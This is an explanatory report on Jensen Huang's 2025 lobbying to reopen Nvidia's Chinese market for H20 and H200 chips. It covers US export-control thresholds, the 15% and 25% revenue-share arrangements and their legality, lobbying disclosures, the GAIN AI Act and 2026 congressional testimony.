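# Jensen Huang's 2025 lobbying to resume Nvidia chip sales to China

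## What did the United States stop Nvidia from selling to China in 2025?

Nvidia, based in Santa Clara, California, designs the chips on which most large AI models run. In April 2025 the US government told the company that it would need an export licence, meaning government permission to ship a controlled product to a named country or buyer, to sell any more H20 chips to China. The H20 was the best AI chip Nvidia could still sell there, and the company had designed it for that market to stay under earlier American limits. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, spent the rest of the year trying to reopen the market and prevent new restrictions. He was still chief executive on 3 December 2026, when senators of both parties questioned him about Nvidia chips smuggled into China at a Senate Banking Committee hearing (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony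 Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

### Training a model and running one

An AI model like those behind chatbots is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Engineers train it by repeatedly passing text through it, measuring how far its output is from the right answer, and slightly adjusting the weights to reduce the error. Nearly all of this is multiplication and addition, and for a large model thousands of chips share the work for weeks. The most important feature of a training chip is how many operations it performs per second, followed by how fast it can exchange results with the chips around it (its interconnect bandwidth).

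The speed of inference, or running a finished model, often depends more on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic speed. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves from memory to the processor. The chip writes a reply one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and for each token it has to fetch the model's weights from memory again. It does little arithmetic on each number it fetches, so its arithmetic units often sit idle until the next weights arrive. American rules long measured arithmetic speed but not memory bandwidth, and Nvidia designed the H20 around that gap.

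### The limits of 2022 and 2023

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the export rules and decides licence applications under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers civilian goods with military uses. BIS says in its published procedures that it weighs the item, its end use, the reliability of each party and any available intelligence. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may also review an application. BIS considers some applications case by case and others under a "presumption of denial", which some lawyers treat as close to a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

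In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick oversaw BIS. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was President Trump's White House adviser on AI. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, chaired by Republican John Moolenaar, gave a platform to China hawks, who want stricter limits on China's access to US technology for national security reasons.

The United States first restricted AI chip sales to China in October 2022, with controls that covered Nvidia's two leading data-centre chips, the A100 and the H100 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). Nvidia responded by selling slower versions in China, the A800 and H800, which cut the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls and China*, 2025). The Chinese firm DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

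BIS closed that route a year later. Its October 2023 rule (Federal Register, 2023) replaced the old criteria with simpler ones based on a chip's "total processing performance" and its "performance density", which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area. The A800 and H800 failed the new test. On 9 November, about two weeks after the rule appeared, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis that Nvidia already had samples of three replacements, the H20, L20 and L2.

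### The H20 and H200 against the threshold

The text in force when the government acted against the H20 is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It defines total processing performance (TPP) as

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

where MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, and bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers it multiplies. Chipmakers already count each multiply-and-add as two operations, so the sum reduces to the speed on the datasheet times the bit length. Chips handle short numbers faster than long ones, and multiplying by the bit length evens that out.

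Manufacturers often advertise a chip's speed with "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the zeros and doubles the headline figure, but BIS counts the speed without it. Nvidia lists the H200, a much stronger chip of the same Hopper generation as the H20, at 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers, with sparsity. Lenovo Press lists both figures, 990 without sparsity and 1,979 with it. Multiplying half of 1,979 by 16, for the 16 bits, gives 15,832. Bernstein Research arrived at the same number, according to the South China Morning Post.

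The H20 figures are less official because Tom's Hardware took them from a reseller's listing, which gave 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. Multiplying 148 by 16 gives 2,368.

| | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second at 16 bits, without sparsity | 148 trillion | about 990 trillion |
| Total processing performance | 2,368 | 15,832 |
| Compared with the 4,800 threshold | 0.49 times | 3.3 times |
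| Memory | 96 GB | 141 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s |

A TPP of 4,800 alone brings a data-centre chip under the strictest controls. The H200 is far above that threshold, and the H20 is at about half of it. But BIS also set lower thresholds for chips with high performance for their size, and these explain the H20's odd specifications. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,400 or more is controlled if its performance density reaches 1.6, and one with a TPP of 1,600 or more is controlled if its density reaches 3.2. The H20's TPP of 2,368 is 32 points below the 2,400 threshold, which is also fair reason to believe the reseller's numbers. To stay below the 3.2 density limit, the H20 needs more than 740 square millimetres of silicon, which favours a very large chip with part of it switched off. The Congressional Research Service describes the H20 as a modified H100 with a reduced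 core count.

Other sources give larger multiples for the H200. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts it at almost ten times the threshold, and the Council on Foreign Relations puts it at nine times more than the permitted maximum. Both seem to measure from 1,600 instead of 4,800. Either way, the H200 has 6.7 times the processing performance of the H20.

The H20 has 15% of the H200's computing power but 83% of its memory bandwidth, so it can generate text for a single user nearly as fast. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 70 gigabytes and fits on either chip. Reading all the weights once takes 17.5 milliseconds on the H20 and 14.6 on the H200. The arithmetic for one token, about two operations per weight, takes less than half a millisecond on the H20 at its peak speed. Memory bandwidth therefore limits the speed for a single user to at most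 about 57 tokens a second on the H20 and 69 on the H200.

The example somewhat overstates the H20's performance. A company that serves many users at once can read the weights once for all of them, which makes arithmetic speed more important. On these idealised figures, arithmetic becomes the limit at about 37 simultaneous users on the H20 and about 206 on the H200. Still, better memory helps inference a lot. The Institute for Progress points out that the H100 and H200 contain the same logic die and that the H200 runs models better because of its superior memory. Patel and colleagues found in 2023 that one of Nvidia's new chips for China would run language models over 20% faster than the H100, which Nvidia could not sell there. They almost certainly meant the H20, because the L20 and L2 have memory that is several times slower.

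In December 2024, BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked type that the H20 uses. The restriction did not apply to the H20 because it excludes memory in the same package as a processor.

### The notice of April 2025

On 9 April 2025, within a week of a dinner that Huang attended at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, the government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export the H20 to China. Nvidia (2025) disclosed this in a Form 8-K, the filing American companies use to report major events between their regular reports. The requirement covered the H20 and any other chip "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". BIS's 2023 test, which was based on how fast a chip calculates, had not covered either kind of bandwidth.

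The government's stated reason was the risk that the chips "may be used in, or diverted to, a supercomputer in China". On 14 April it added that the requirement would last indefinitely. US rules already restricted supplying chips to Chinese supercomputers above a certain size, and the Institute for Progress argued that Tencent, one of the H20's buyers, had very likely broken those rules by putting H20s in a facility used to train a large model. Whether that made the chip dangerous enough to block became one of the year's main disputes.

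The requirement applied to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, to other countries under a US arms embargo, and to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in any of these places. A Chinese firm could not avoid it by ordering the chips through a subsidiary in Singapore, for example. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*, a law firm's note to clients, attributed the requirement to BIS and listed Nvidia's rival AMD among the companies affected. Fortune (2025) identified AMD's chip as the MI308 and reported that Nvidia's shares fell almost 7% in after-hours trading.

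The restriction was a licence requirement, not a ban, but nobody outside the government knew whether BIS would grant any licences, and Nvidia treated the market as closed in its accounts. BIS notified the companies directly. The Congressional Research Service cites a Federal Register notice for most of the other controls, but only Nvidia's filing for this one. Even when BIS publishes a rule, ECRA lets it skip the usual period of public comment. Officials could impose and lift such a restriction quickly, without a vote in Congress, and BIS did approve H20 sales in August 2025.

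### What it cost Nvidia

In the filing, Nvidia warned of charges of up to about $5.5 billion for H20 stock, purchase commitments and related reserves, because it had built or ordered chips for China that it could no longer count on selling there. On 28 May, Nvidia (2025) reported an actual charge of $4.5 billion for the quarter that ended on 27 April. H20 sales that quarter were $4.6 billion, about a tenth of the company's $44.1 billion in revenue, although the restriction came with more than two weeks of the quarter left.

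Apart from the write-down, Nvidia said it had been unable to ship a further $2.5 billion of H20s in that quarter. It forecast revenue of about $45 billion for the next quarter and estimated that the restriction had reduced that forecast by roughly $8 billion, or about 15%. The Institute for Progress put pending H20 exports to ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and other Chinese technology companies at over 1.3 million chips, worth more than $16 billion.

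In the financial year that ended in January 2025, before the restriction, China including Hong Kong accounted for about $17 billion, or 13%, of Nvidia's revenue. The company sorts sales by the customer's billing address, so the share of chips that ended up in China may have been different. Either way, Nvidia could survive the loss, as its total revenue in the quarter of the write-down was 69% higher than a year before. But Huang stood to lose a large market that he expected to grow, and Nvidia had a chip that no one else was likely to buy.

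### Two limits on charging for exports

When the administration later agreed to license sales, it wanted a percentage of the proceeds. The Export Control Reform Act and the Constitution both restrict the government's power to take money for exports.

The first is section 4815(c) of title 50 of the US Code, under which "no fee may be charged in connection with" the "submission, processing, or consideration" of an application for an export licence, or of other authorisations and requests under ECRA's regulations. BIS therefore may not sell licences or charge for reviewing applications. It is unsettled whether "in connection with" also covers other payments. The phrase could include a payment that the government collects under another law but ties to a licence. As of March 2026, the Congressional Research Service knew of no court decision that interpreted it.

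The second is the Export Clause, in Article I, Section 9 of the Constitution: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." It binds Congress as well as the president, so Congress could not authorise such a tax by passing a new law. The Supreme Court has read the clause broadly. It has struck down taxes on the goods themselves, and also a tax on bills of lading (the documents that accompany a shipment) and taxes on marine insurance for export cargoes, because these burdened exporting. A general tax that also falls on exporters is lawful, and so is a user fee for a government service. But the fee must roughly match the exporter's use of the service, and courts are less likely to accept a charge as a user fee when the government bases it on the quantity or value of the goods.

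## How did Huang and Nvidia lobby the president and Congress?

BIS could lift the H20 restriction without Congress, so Huang most needed to persuade the president and his commerce secretary. He mostly lobbied them himself, in person or by phone. Nvidia relied on a growing team of professional lobbyists to influence Congress, which could write limits into law that Trump could not lift on his own. Huang also went to the Capitol himself when a bill threatened the company late in the year.

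### The dinner at Mar-a-Lago

Huang met Trump at the White House on 31 January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek's chatbot alarmed Washington. In February, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, jointly called for controls on the H20. By early April, people in the chip industry widely expected such controls.

On Friday 4 April Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago. Feng and Allyn (2025) reported for NPR, in *Trump administration backs off Nvidia’s ‘H20’ chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner*, that it cost $1 million a head. They did not report that Huang paid, and they wrote that it was unclear whether he spoke to Trump there. Two anonymous sources told them that officials had worked on the H20 controls for months and could have imposed them that week, but the White House put the plan on hold after the dinner. One source said the change came after Nvidia promised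 new investment in American AI data centres.

NPR published this on the afternoon of 9 April. The government notified Nvidia of the licence requirement the same day, but the company did not disclose it until the following week. The sources may have described a real pause that officials then ended, or they may have been out of date. BIS had lost many senior staff in February, and a third source told NPR that the shortage was slowing the rules down. Either way, the government restricted H20 exports five days after the dinner, which counts against the claim that a million dollars bought permission for them.

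### Meetings and calls

Huang's later meetings with Trump were closer in time to decisions he wanted. He met Trump at the White House on 10 July, and four days later Nvidia announced that the government had assured it that it would receive H20 licences. He met the president again on 6 August, and BIS began licensing H20 sales that month.

On 3 December, Huang had another closed-door meeting with Trump, then met Republican senators (Brown, 2025). Huang said that he and Trump had discussed export controls but declined to give specifics (Taipei Times, 2025). Officials were already discussing whether to allow H200 sales to China, and on 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the chip to approved Chinese customers.

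Huang described his contacts with the administration under oath on 1 December 2026, in a closed interview with two House committees. The committees were investigating whether controlled chips had reached forbidden buyers through Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company. During the controversy, Huang had resigned in November 2026 and returned 11 days later with Trump's help. A Justice Department official said the week of the interview that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

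The committees released the 253-page transcript three days later. *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang named Trump and Lutnick as his two main contacts. He said he spoke with Trump a handful of times over a year, generally by phone, and met Lutnick about as often. He rarely exchanged texts with Trump and never emailed him. Other Nvidia employees usually attended his meetings with the two men, but Huang generally took Trump's calls in private.

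The "handful" is a loose figure. Huang's known meetings with Trump in 2025 nearly amount to a handful even without counting phone calls, and he was answering a question about the period before October 2026, so he may have had a different twelve months in mind. His testimony confirms that the calls could be about real business, since he said under oath that he and Trump had personally haggled over the government's share of H200 sales (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*).

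Much of this will be hard to check, since the only other witness to the private calls is probably Trump. Huang told the committees, "On a routine basis, I remove messages," and said he had changed the settings for some of them. Asked whether he had deleted messages exchanged with Trump or Lutnick, he said he did not recall. He acknowledged direct contact with senior Chinese officials but denied that they had asked him to oppose tighter controls or to lobby Trump for sales of the H200 or of Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation of chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) counts 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know". The two Republican chairmen published those numbers to criticise him, and anyone interviewed at length on many subjects will honestly not know or remember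 some things.

### Investment pledges

On 14 April 2025, five days after the licence notice, Nvidia announced that it planned to work with manufacturers such as TSMC and Foxconn to produce up to $500 billion of AI infrastructure in the United States over four years. The $500 billion was the value of the equipment they hoped to make, not an amount Nvidia had promised to spend.

This may be the investment that NPR's source had heard about. If so, the offer did not prevent the restriction. It did give Huang something to discuss with politicians who cared more about factories than about China. Senators Mark Kelly and Ruben Gallego, both Arizona Democrats, celebrated Nvidia's commitment to build AI supercomputers entirely in the United States, according to Legis1, a service that tracks Congress. Nvidia had other reasons to make such a pledge. Trump was threatening tariffs on imported electronics,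 and Apple had announced its own $500 billion programme in February.

### The $25 million for the ballroom

According to Novaknown's *Nvidia Paid $25M for Trump's Ballroom* (2026), someone from the White House asked Nvidia in October 2025 for $25 million towards the ballroom Trump was building there, and Nvidia paid and asked not to be named. Huang had said publicly that Nvidia was contributing, but not how much. The amount came out a year later, when The Washington Post obtained a confidential list of donors. *Nvidia and Apple each gave $25M to Trump’s ballroom, Washington Post says* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported both companies' contributions from the list. Huang confirmed Nvidia's figure at the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026.

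In his House interview, Huang acknowledged that the White House had solicited the gift. "I don't know who did, but it wasn't him," he said of Trump, adding that to his knowledge it was not Lutnick either. NBC News, citing a single anonymous person familiar with the matter, reported that the request came from Meredith O'Rourke, Trump's longtime political fundraiser (The Intellectualist, 2026, *Nvidia Sought Secrecy for $25 Million Trump Ballroom Donation, Records Show*). The two accounts are compatible if O'Rourke was raising money on the White House's behalf.

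Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, connected the gift with the H200 decision, telling reporters that the administration had allowed the sales "within a couple of months" of the gift (The Asian Age, *US Lawmaker*, 2026). On the television channel MS NOW, he said, "They were trying to do something illegal" (Palmer, *Trump Hit With Explosive Claim After Secret Testimony*, 2026). In a statement after the interview, Nvidia referred in general terms to transparency and cooperation with the government.

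The dates establish a conflict of interest, because the White House asked for a large sum from a company that was waiting for a decision worth billions of dollars that only the president could make. The dates alone don't prove that the money was traded for the decision. A bribery case would have to connect the payment to an official act, and nobody has produced a message or a witness that does so. Apple gave the same amount and had no H200 chips to sell, which suggests that fundraisers may have asked big technology companies for a standard sum. Apple had its own interests in Trump's decisions, on tariffs for example, so this does not make the practice any better. The gift cannot explain the reversal on the H20, because BIS was already licensing those sales two months before the request, so any effect on China policy would have been on the H200.

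### The lobbying disclosures

Federal law requires companies and lobbying firms to file quarterly disclosures of their lobbying costs and the issues they worked on. Nvidia spent $940,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2025, according to Quiver Quantitative, a site that tracks the filings, and $1.9 million in the third, according to Legis1. The investor coalition ICCR puts the total for the first three quarters at $3.46 million, which leaves about $620,000 for the second.

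| Quarter of 2025 | Nvidia's reported lobbying |
|---|---|
| January to March | $940,000 |
| April to June | about $620,000 |
| July to September | $1.9 million |
| October to December | $1.44 million, later $1.46 million |

Nvidia spent the least on lobbying in the quarter when it lost the Chinese market for its H20 chip. Its spending tripled in the summer, while the Senate worked on new chip limits.

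These figures add up to $4.90 million, or $4.92 million with the later fourth-quarter figure. Issue One, which campaigns against money in politics, gives $4.95 million in *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, and the Revolving Door Project, another critic of corporate influence, gives $4.97 million. Amended reports probably explain the differences. Quiver Quantitative recorded $1.44 million and then $1.46 million for the fourth quarter, and codes in Congress.wiki's list of filings suggest that Nvidia also amended its first- and third-quarter reports. On any of these counts, the total was nearly eight times the $640,000 that Nvidia spent in 2024. By Issue One's figures, 2025 accounted for four-fifths of Nvidia's federal lobbying spending since December 2022.

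It was still a small operation beside those of the other big technology companies. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* relays totals from Bloomberg that can stand next to Issue One's:

| Company | 2025, Issue One | 2025, Bloomberg |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.29 million | $26.29 million |
| Amazon | not listed | $17.89 million |
| Alphabet | $16.62 million | $13.10 million |
| Microsoft | $10.1 million | $9.36 million |
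| Nvidia | $4.95 million | $4.9 million |

Nvidia declared $4.95 million in lobbying spending for 2025, about as much as it took in from sales every fifteen minutes early that year. The ballroom gift alone was five times that amount.

Nvidia spent part of the money on outside firms. Legis1 lists Tiber Creek Group, Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck and BGR Government Affairs, and Congress.wiki adds The Nickles Group, which reported $320,000 from Nvidia across four filings. According to Legis1, Brownstein's team for Nvidia included Ed Royce, a former chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Two firms that took Nvidia on as a client in August 2025 reported $40,000 for the third quarter and $120,000 for the fourth. The $4.95 million should already include these fees, because a company's own report is supposed to count what it pays outside firms.

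Nvidia's third-quarter *Lobbying Report* (U.S. Senate, 2025) lists two bills under trade policy, the Chip Security Act and the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The NDAA is the annual defence policy bill, and members of Congress attach other measures to it because it nearly always passes. The report identifies one NDAA amendment only by its number, S.A. 3505, which is probably the GAIN AI Act. Anthropic listed the GAIN AI Act by name that quarter, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025).

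The same report names five lobbyists, four of whom had worked in Congress, the executive branch or both. Huang is not listed, and the law did not require him to be. An employee counts as a lobbyist only after making more than one lobbying contact and spending at least 20% of their working time for the employer on lobbying over three months. A chief executive who calls the president a few times a year falls far below that threshold. Nvidia may have included some of the cost of Huang's Washington trips in its total, but the form does not require the dates of calls or what anyone said. The offices Nvidia listed for its lobbying on trade include the Commerce Department, the Treasury, the National Security Council and two other White House policy bodies, but not the president. The disclosures therefore cover the staff's work well but omit most of what Huang did himself.

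### The GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act (short for Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence) would have required chipmakers to offer their powerful AI chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. A company applying for an export licence would have had to certify that it had done so and had no backlog of American orders. When American demand exceeds supply, as it did for Nvidia's best chips in 2025, such a rule can work much like a ban, even though the bill did not prohibit exports outright.

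Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, sponsored the measure with Warren's support, and the Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of its version of the NDAA. Microsoft and Anthropic backed it. Both buy or rent large amounts of computing power, so they stood to gain from priority access to chips.

Nvidia replied that the bill addressed a problem that did not exist. It said it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones, and that the bill would restrict competition around the world. It compared the measure to the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden administration plan to cap chip exports to most countries, which the Trump administration had dropped. The comparison fits a broad version of the bill, like the one Axios described in October, which put American buyers ahead of all international ones, but it is weaker for the version limited to arms-embargoed countries. The sponsors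 argued that American start-ups and universities should not have to wait behind Chinese companies. Nvidia's case also has a gap, because the certificate would have been easy to sign if no American customer was waiting. The company's better argument was about uncertainty, since a Chinese customer could hardly plan a data centre around chips that any American buyer might claim first.

The White House took Nvidia's side, and in November officials urged lawmakers to leave the measure out of the final defence bill.

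Huang went to the Capitol on 3 December, the same day he saw Trump. He pressed members of the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls, to drop the provision, according to The National (2025). The meeting was held behind closed doors and without the Democrats. Some Republicans called it productive, but John Kennedy of Louisiana remained sceptical about selling advanced chips to China, the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* reported. Warren said that Huang should instead testify "publicly and under oath". Huang also gave a public talk at a Washington think tank that day, published as CSIS's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025).

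By early that afternoon, Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) had reported that lawmakers had kept the GAIN AI Act out of the NDAA. They had probably decided before Huang met the senators, so the months of staff lobbying and the White House's opposition are more likely causes than his visit. Trump signed the NDAA without the act on 18 December.

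In a June 2026 letter released by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Warren again asked Huang to appear at a public hearing. Nvidia (2026) replied two days later that he was unable to attend. He testified in public before the committee on 3 December 2026, exactly a year after the closed meeting.

### The Chip Security Act and lobbying in 2026

The Chip Security Act, which Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require export-controlled chips to have a way to verify their location, so that the government could detect smuggling. Nvidia has publicly opposed "kill switches" and back doors in its chips, arguing that hackers could exploit them. The bill's core requirement is narrower, since a chip can report its approximate location without anyone being able to turn it off.

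Nvidia was still lobbying on the Chip Security Act in the first quarter of 2026, when it spent $1.29 million on lobbying. Its report for that quarter (Nvidia, 2026) no longer lists S.A. 3505, but it adds the next year's NDAA, the Remote Access Security Act, which covers the use of controlled chips over the internet, and the AI OVERWATCH Act. The last of these, from House Foreign Affairs chairman Brian Mast, would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips. In the second quarter, Anthropic spent $1.97 million on federal lobbying, more than Nvidia, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

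When Mast and Moolenaar released Huang's testimony on 4 December 2026, they were still calling on Congress to pass export control legislation before the end of the year. If the GAIN AI Act and the Chip Security Act do not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, they will lapse and their supporters will have to reintroduce them.

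## What did the licence deals require, and what did they deliver?

On 14 July 2025, three months after the government restricted the H20, Nvidia announced that officials had assured it they would grant licences. The licence requirement stayed in force. Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, calls the change a quiet reversal. By the end of the year, the change had led to two revenue-share deals, in which the government expects a percentage of sales in return for export licences. Trump wanted 15% for the H20 and later 25% for the H200.

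### Why did the administration reverse itself?

Lutnick defended the decision on CNBC the next day. He said that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that selling it would keep Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Sacks argued that a ban would hand the Chinese market to Huawei, Nvidia's strongest competitor there. Neither argument explains why the government changed course in July, because officials could have made both in April.

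The trade talks with China fit the timing better. In April China had restricted exports of rare-earth magnets, which American carmakers and arms manufacturers need, and American and Chinese negotiators met in Geneva in May and in London in June. Lutnick said that the H20 decision was part of the agreement on magnets. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the restriction a negotiating chip that the United States had used in both cities. These accounts are hard to reconcile with the reason the government gave Nvidia in April, which was the risk that H20s would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, because China's agreement to sell magnets did not reduce that risk. Officials also had an incentive to present a favour to an American company as a concession to China.

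Another explanation is that Huang persuaded Trump. He saw the president on 10 July, four days before the announcement, and Trump later said that Huang had asked him for relief from the restrictions. Some in the White House already favoured looser limits, and Sacks had spent the spring arguing for selling American chips widely abroad. The explanations are compatible, since the talks gave Trump something to gain from a reversal, Sacks already supported one, and Huang raised it directly with Trump, who alone could order it.

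### How the 15% deal came about

The government issued no licences for more than three weeks after the promise. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in the company's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that the government began reviewing applications in late July. *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue* (Lowenkron and Sasso, 2025) cites a Financial Times report that Huang met Trump on Wednesday 6 August and that the Commerce Department started issuing licences that Friday. Nvidia's quarterly report also dates the first licences to August, although Fortune (2025) puts them in July.

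On 10 August, Lowenkron and Sasso reported that Nvidia had agreed to give the US government 15% of its H20 revenue from China to secure the licences, citing an anonymous person familiar with the matter. AMD had accepted the same terms for its MI308.

Trump confirmed the 15% at a White House news conference the next day, according to Michigan Public's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15%* (2025). He said he had asked Huang for 20% and that Huang had talked him down. He also called the H20 obsolete, which made the sale sound harmless but didn't explain why anyone would pay so much for the chip.

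With its August results, Nvidia estimated that it could sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter if the political obstacles cleared. The government's share would then have been

$$0.15 \times \$2\text{ billion} = \$300\text{ million} \quad\text{to}\quad 0.15 \times \$5\text{ billion} = \$750\text{ million}$$

for one quarter. At the rate of sales before the restriction, $4.6 billion a quarter, it would have come to about $2.8 billion a year.

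The terms were better for Nvidia than they look, because it had already written off $4.5 billion of H20 stock and commitments. A 15% charge on revenue would normally take roughly a fifth of gross profit at the company's margins that summer, but keeping 85% of the price of written-off chips was far better than leaving them unsold. Nvidia did sell about $650 million of H20s to a single customer outside China in the quarter to July 2025.

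### Could the government charge it?

The Export Control Reform Act bars fees in connection with a licence application, and the Constitution bars taxes on exports. The 15% deal was hard to reconcile with either. If the companies were paying to secure licences, the payment was connected with their applications in the ordinary sense of the words. A percentage of sales is also hard to justify as a user fee rather than a tax, because BIS does no more work on a licence when the chips sell for more.

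The government's best defence was that the companies had agreed to pay, whereas a tax is compulsory. But Nvidia could refuse only by giving up the exports, and any exporter can avoid an export tax that way. The government could also have argued that the payment was due on sales, not on the licence application. That would help it under the Export Control Reform Act, but it would make the charge look even more like a tax on exports.

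Several former officials objected immediately. Peter Harrell, who had worked on international economics in the Biden White House, said the Constitution flatly forbids export taxes. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under George W. Bush, said the controls were meant to protect national security, not to raise revenue, and compared the arrangement to bribery or blackmail. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House China committee, made a similar point. "Chip export controls aren't bargaining chips," he told the Associated Press, in a remark Cameron quotes.

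The administration mostly defended the deal as good business. Bessent presented it as a model for other companies that wanted to sell sensitive technology to China, according to Fortune (2025). The administration offered less of a legal defence. Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, said the day after Trump's announcement that the Commerce Department was still working out the deal's legality and mechanics. Nvidia and AMD had the clearest grounds to sue but were unlikely to do so, since they were waiting for licences.

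### Nvidia did not pay the 15%

Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, settled the question of payment in testimony under oath on 2 December 2026 to the two House committees that had interviewed Huang. The chairmen announced its release in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript* (2026).

Teter said the administration had "expressed an intent or expectation" that Nvidia would pay. Gooding's *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony* quotes him as saying he had replied that the company would not, because "there's no regulation, no statute, there's no nothing". He cited the bans on licence fees and export taxes. He added that Nvidia had not shipped very much, and that on what it did ship "we didn't pay any 15 percent".

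In an August 2025 filing, Nvidia reported that it held licences for certain customers but had shipped nothing under them. It described the 15% revenue share as an "expectation" among officials and said the government had published no regulation requiring it. It also warned that a request for a share of revenue might expose it to litigation (quoted in Capital Brief, 2025). According to Game Industry Library's summary of Nvidia's next quarterly report, the company had earned only about $50 million from H20s under the licences by late October, which would make a 15% share about $7.5 million.

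The filings support Teter's account of the small volume and the missing regulation, but the evidence that Nvidia paid nothing is his sworn word. His testimony corrects the reports of August 2025 that Nvidia had "agreed" to pay. Huang may well have agreed in conversation with Trump before the company's lawyers declined to act on it. Nvidia also risked annoying the president over only $7.5 million, and the argument might have gone differently over $750 million. Teter spoke only for Nvidia, so his testimony doesn't show what AMD did.

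### The H200 and the 25% tariff

On 8 December 2025, Trump cleared the H200 for approved Chinese customers and said that 25% would go to the US government. The newer Blackwell chips remained off limits. The announcement followed a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, and months of lobbying by Huang, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report on AsiaOne.

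This time the administration wrote rules, and in January 2026 BIS began to consider H200 applications case by case, subject to security conditions. A US laboratory had to test the chips, and a company could export no more than half the quantity it sold domestically, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). Nvidia helped work out the conditions for individual buyers. The chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP and a House colleague complained that the company had helped Chinese firms such as Alibaba negotiate them.

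The government also found a different way to collect its money. Under the arrangement, the H200, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, goes to the United States before going to the Chinese buyer, though it could be shipped directly to China. The importer owes a 25% tariff when the chip enters the United States, under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which allows tariffs for reasons of national security. The chip undergoes the laboratory test there, but the detour exists largely so that the government can charge the tariff, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) also describes it.

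The tariff created the legal requirement to pay that Teter had said was missing. The Constitution permits taxes on imports, and this one does not rest on the law that governs export licences. A court could still decide that the tariff is a charge on exports collected at import, because the chips enter the country only to be sent abroad again. The ban on licence fees might also apply if the licence depends on paying the tariff.

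The two Nvidia witnesses gave different impressions of how Trump arrived at 25%. Huang told the committees that Trump had opened at 50% for the H200. "I thought 50 percent was too high, and I suggested 15 percent," he said, according to Cameron. When Trump decided on 25%, Huang accepted. According to Teter, Trump was "casting around" and asking what would happen if he added a fee of 5, 10, 15 or 25%, and Huang's role was to explain the effect on the business. Gooding does not report Teter mentioning an opening demand for 50%.

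Teter and Huang may have been describing different conversations, since the questions to Teter were largely about the H20 deal. Huang's account deserves more weight on who proposed what, because he was the one talking to Trump, often with nobody else from Nvidia on the line. The difference still matters, because Teter described an executive giving information to a president who was setting a charge, while Huang described the two men bargaining over the price of a licence. Huang's version is legally worse for Nvidia, which is a reason to believe it. By his account, he offered 15% on the H200 after the company had declined to pay 15% on the H20. Asked about a future sale of Blackwell chips on the same 25% terms, he said Nvidia would "of course comply".

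### Beijing discourages the purchases

Both deals assumed that Chinese companies would be allowed to buy. At the end of July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia announced the H20's return, China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks in the chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had a back door. In August, Capital Brief noted, Chinese authorities urged local firms not to use the H20. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers addicted had offended senior officials there, so one of the administration's public arguments for the sales may have contributed to their failure. Beijing also had a more lasting motive, since it wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips.

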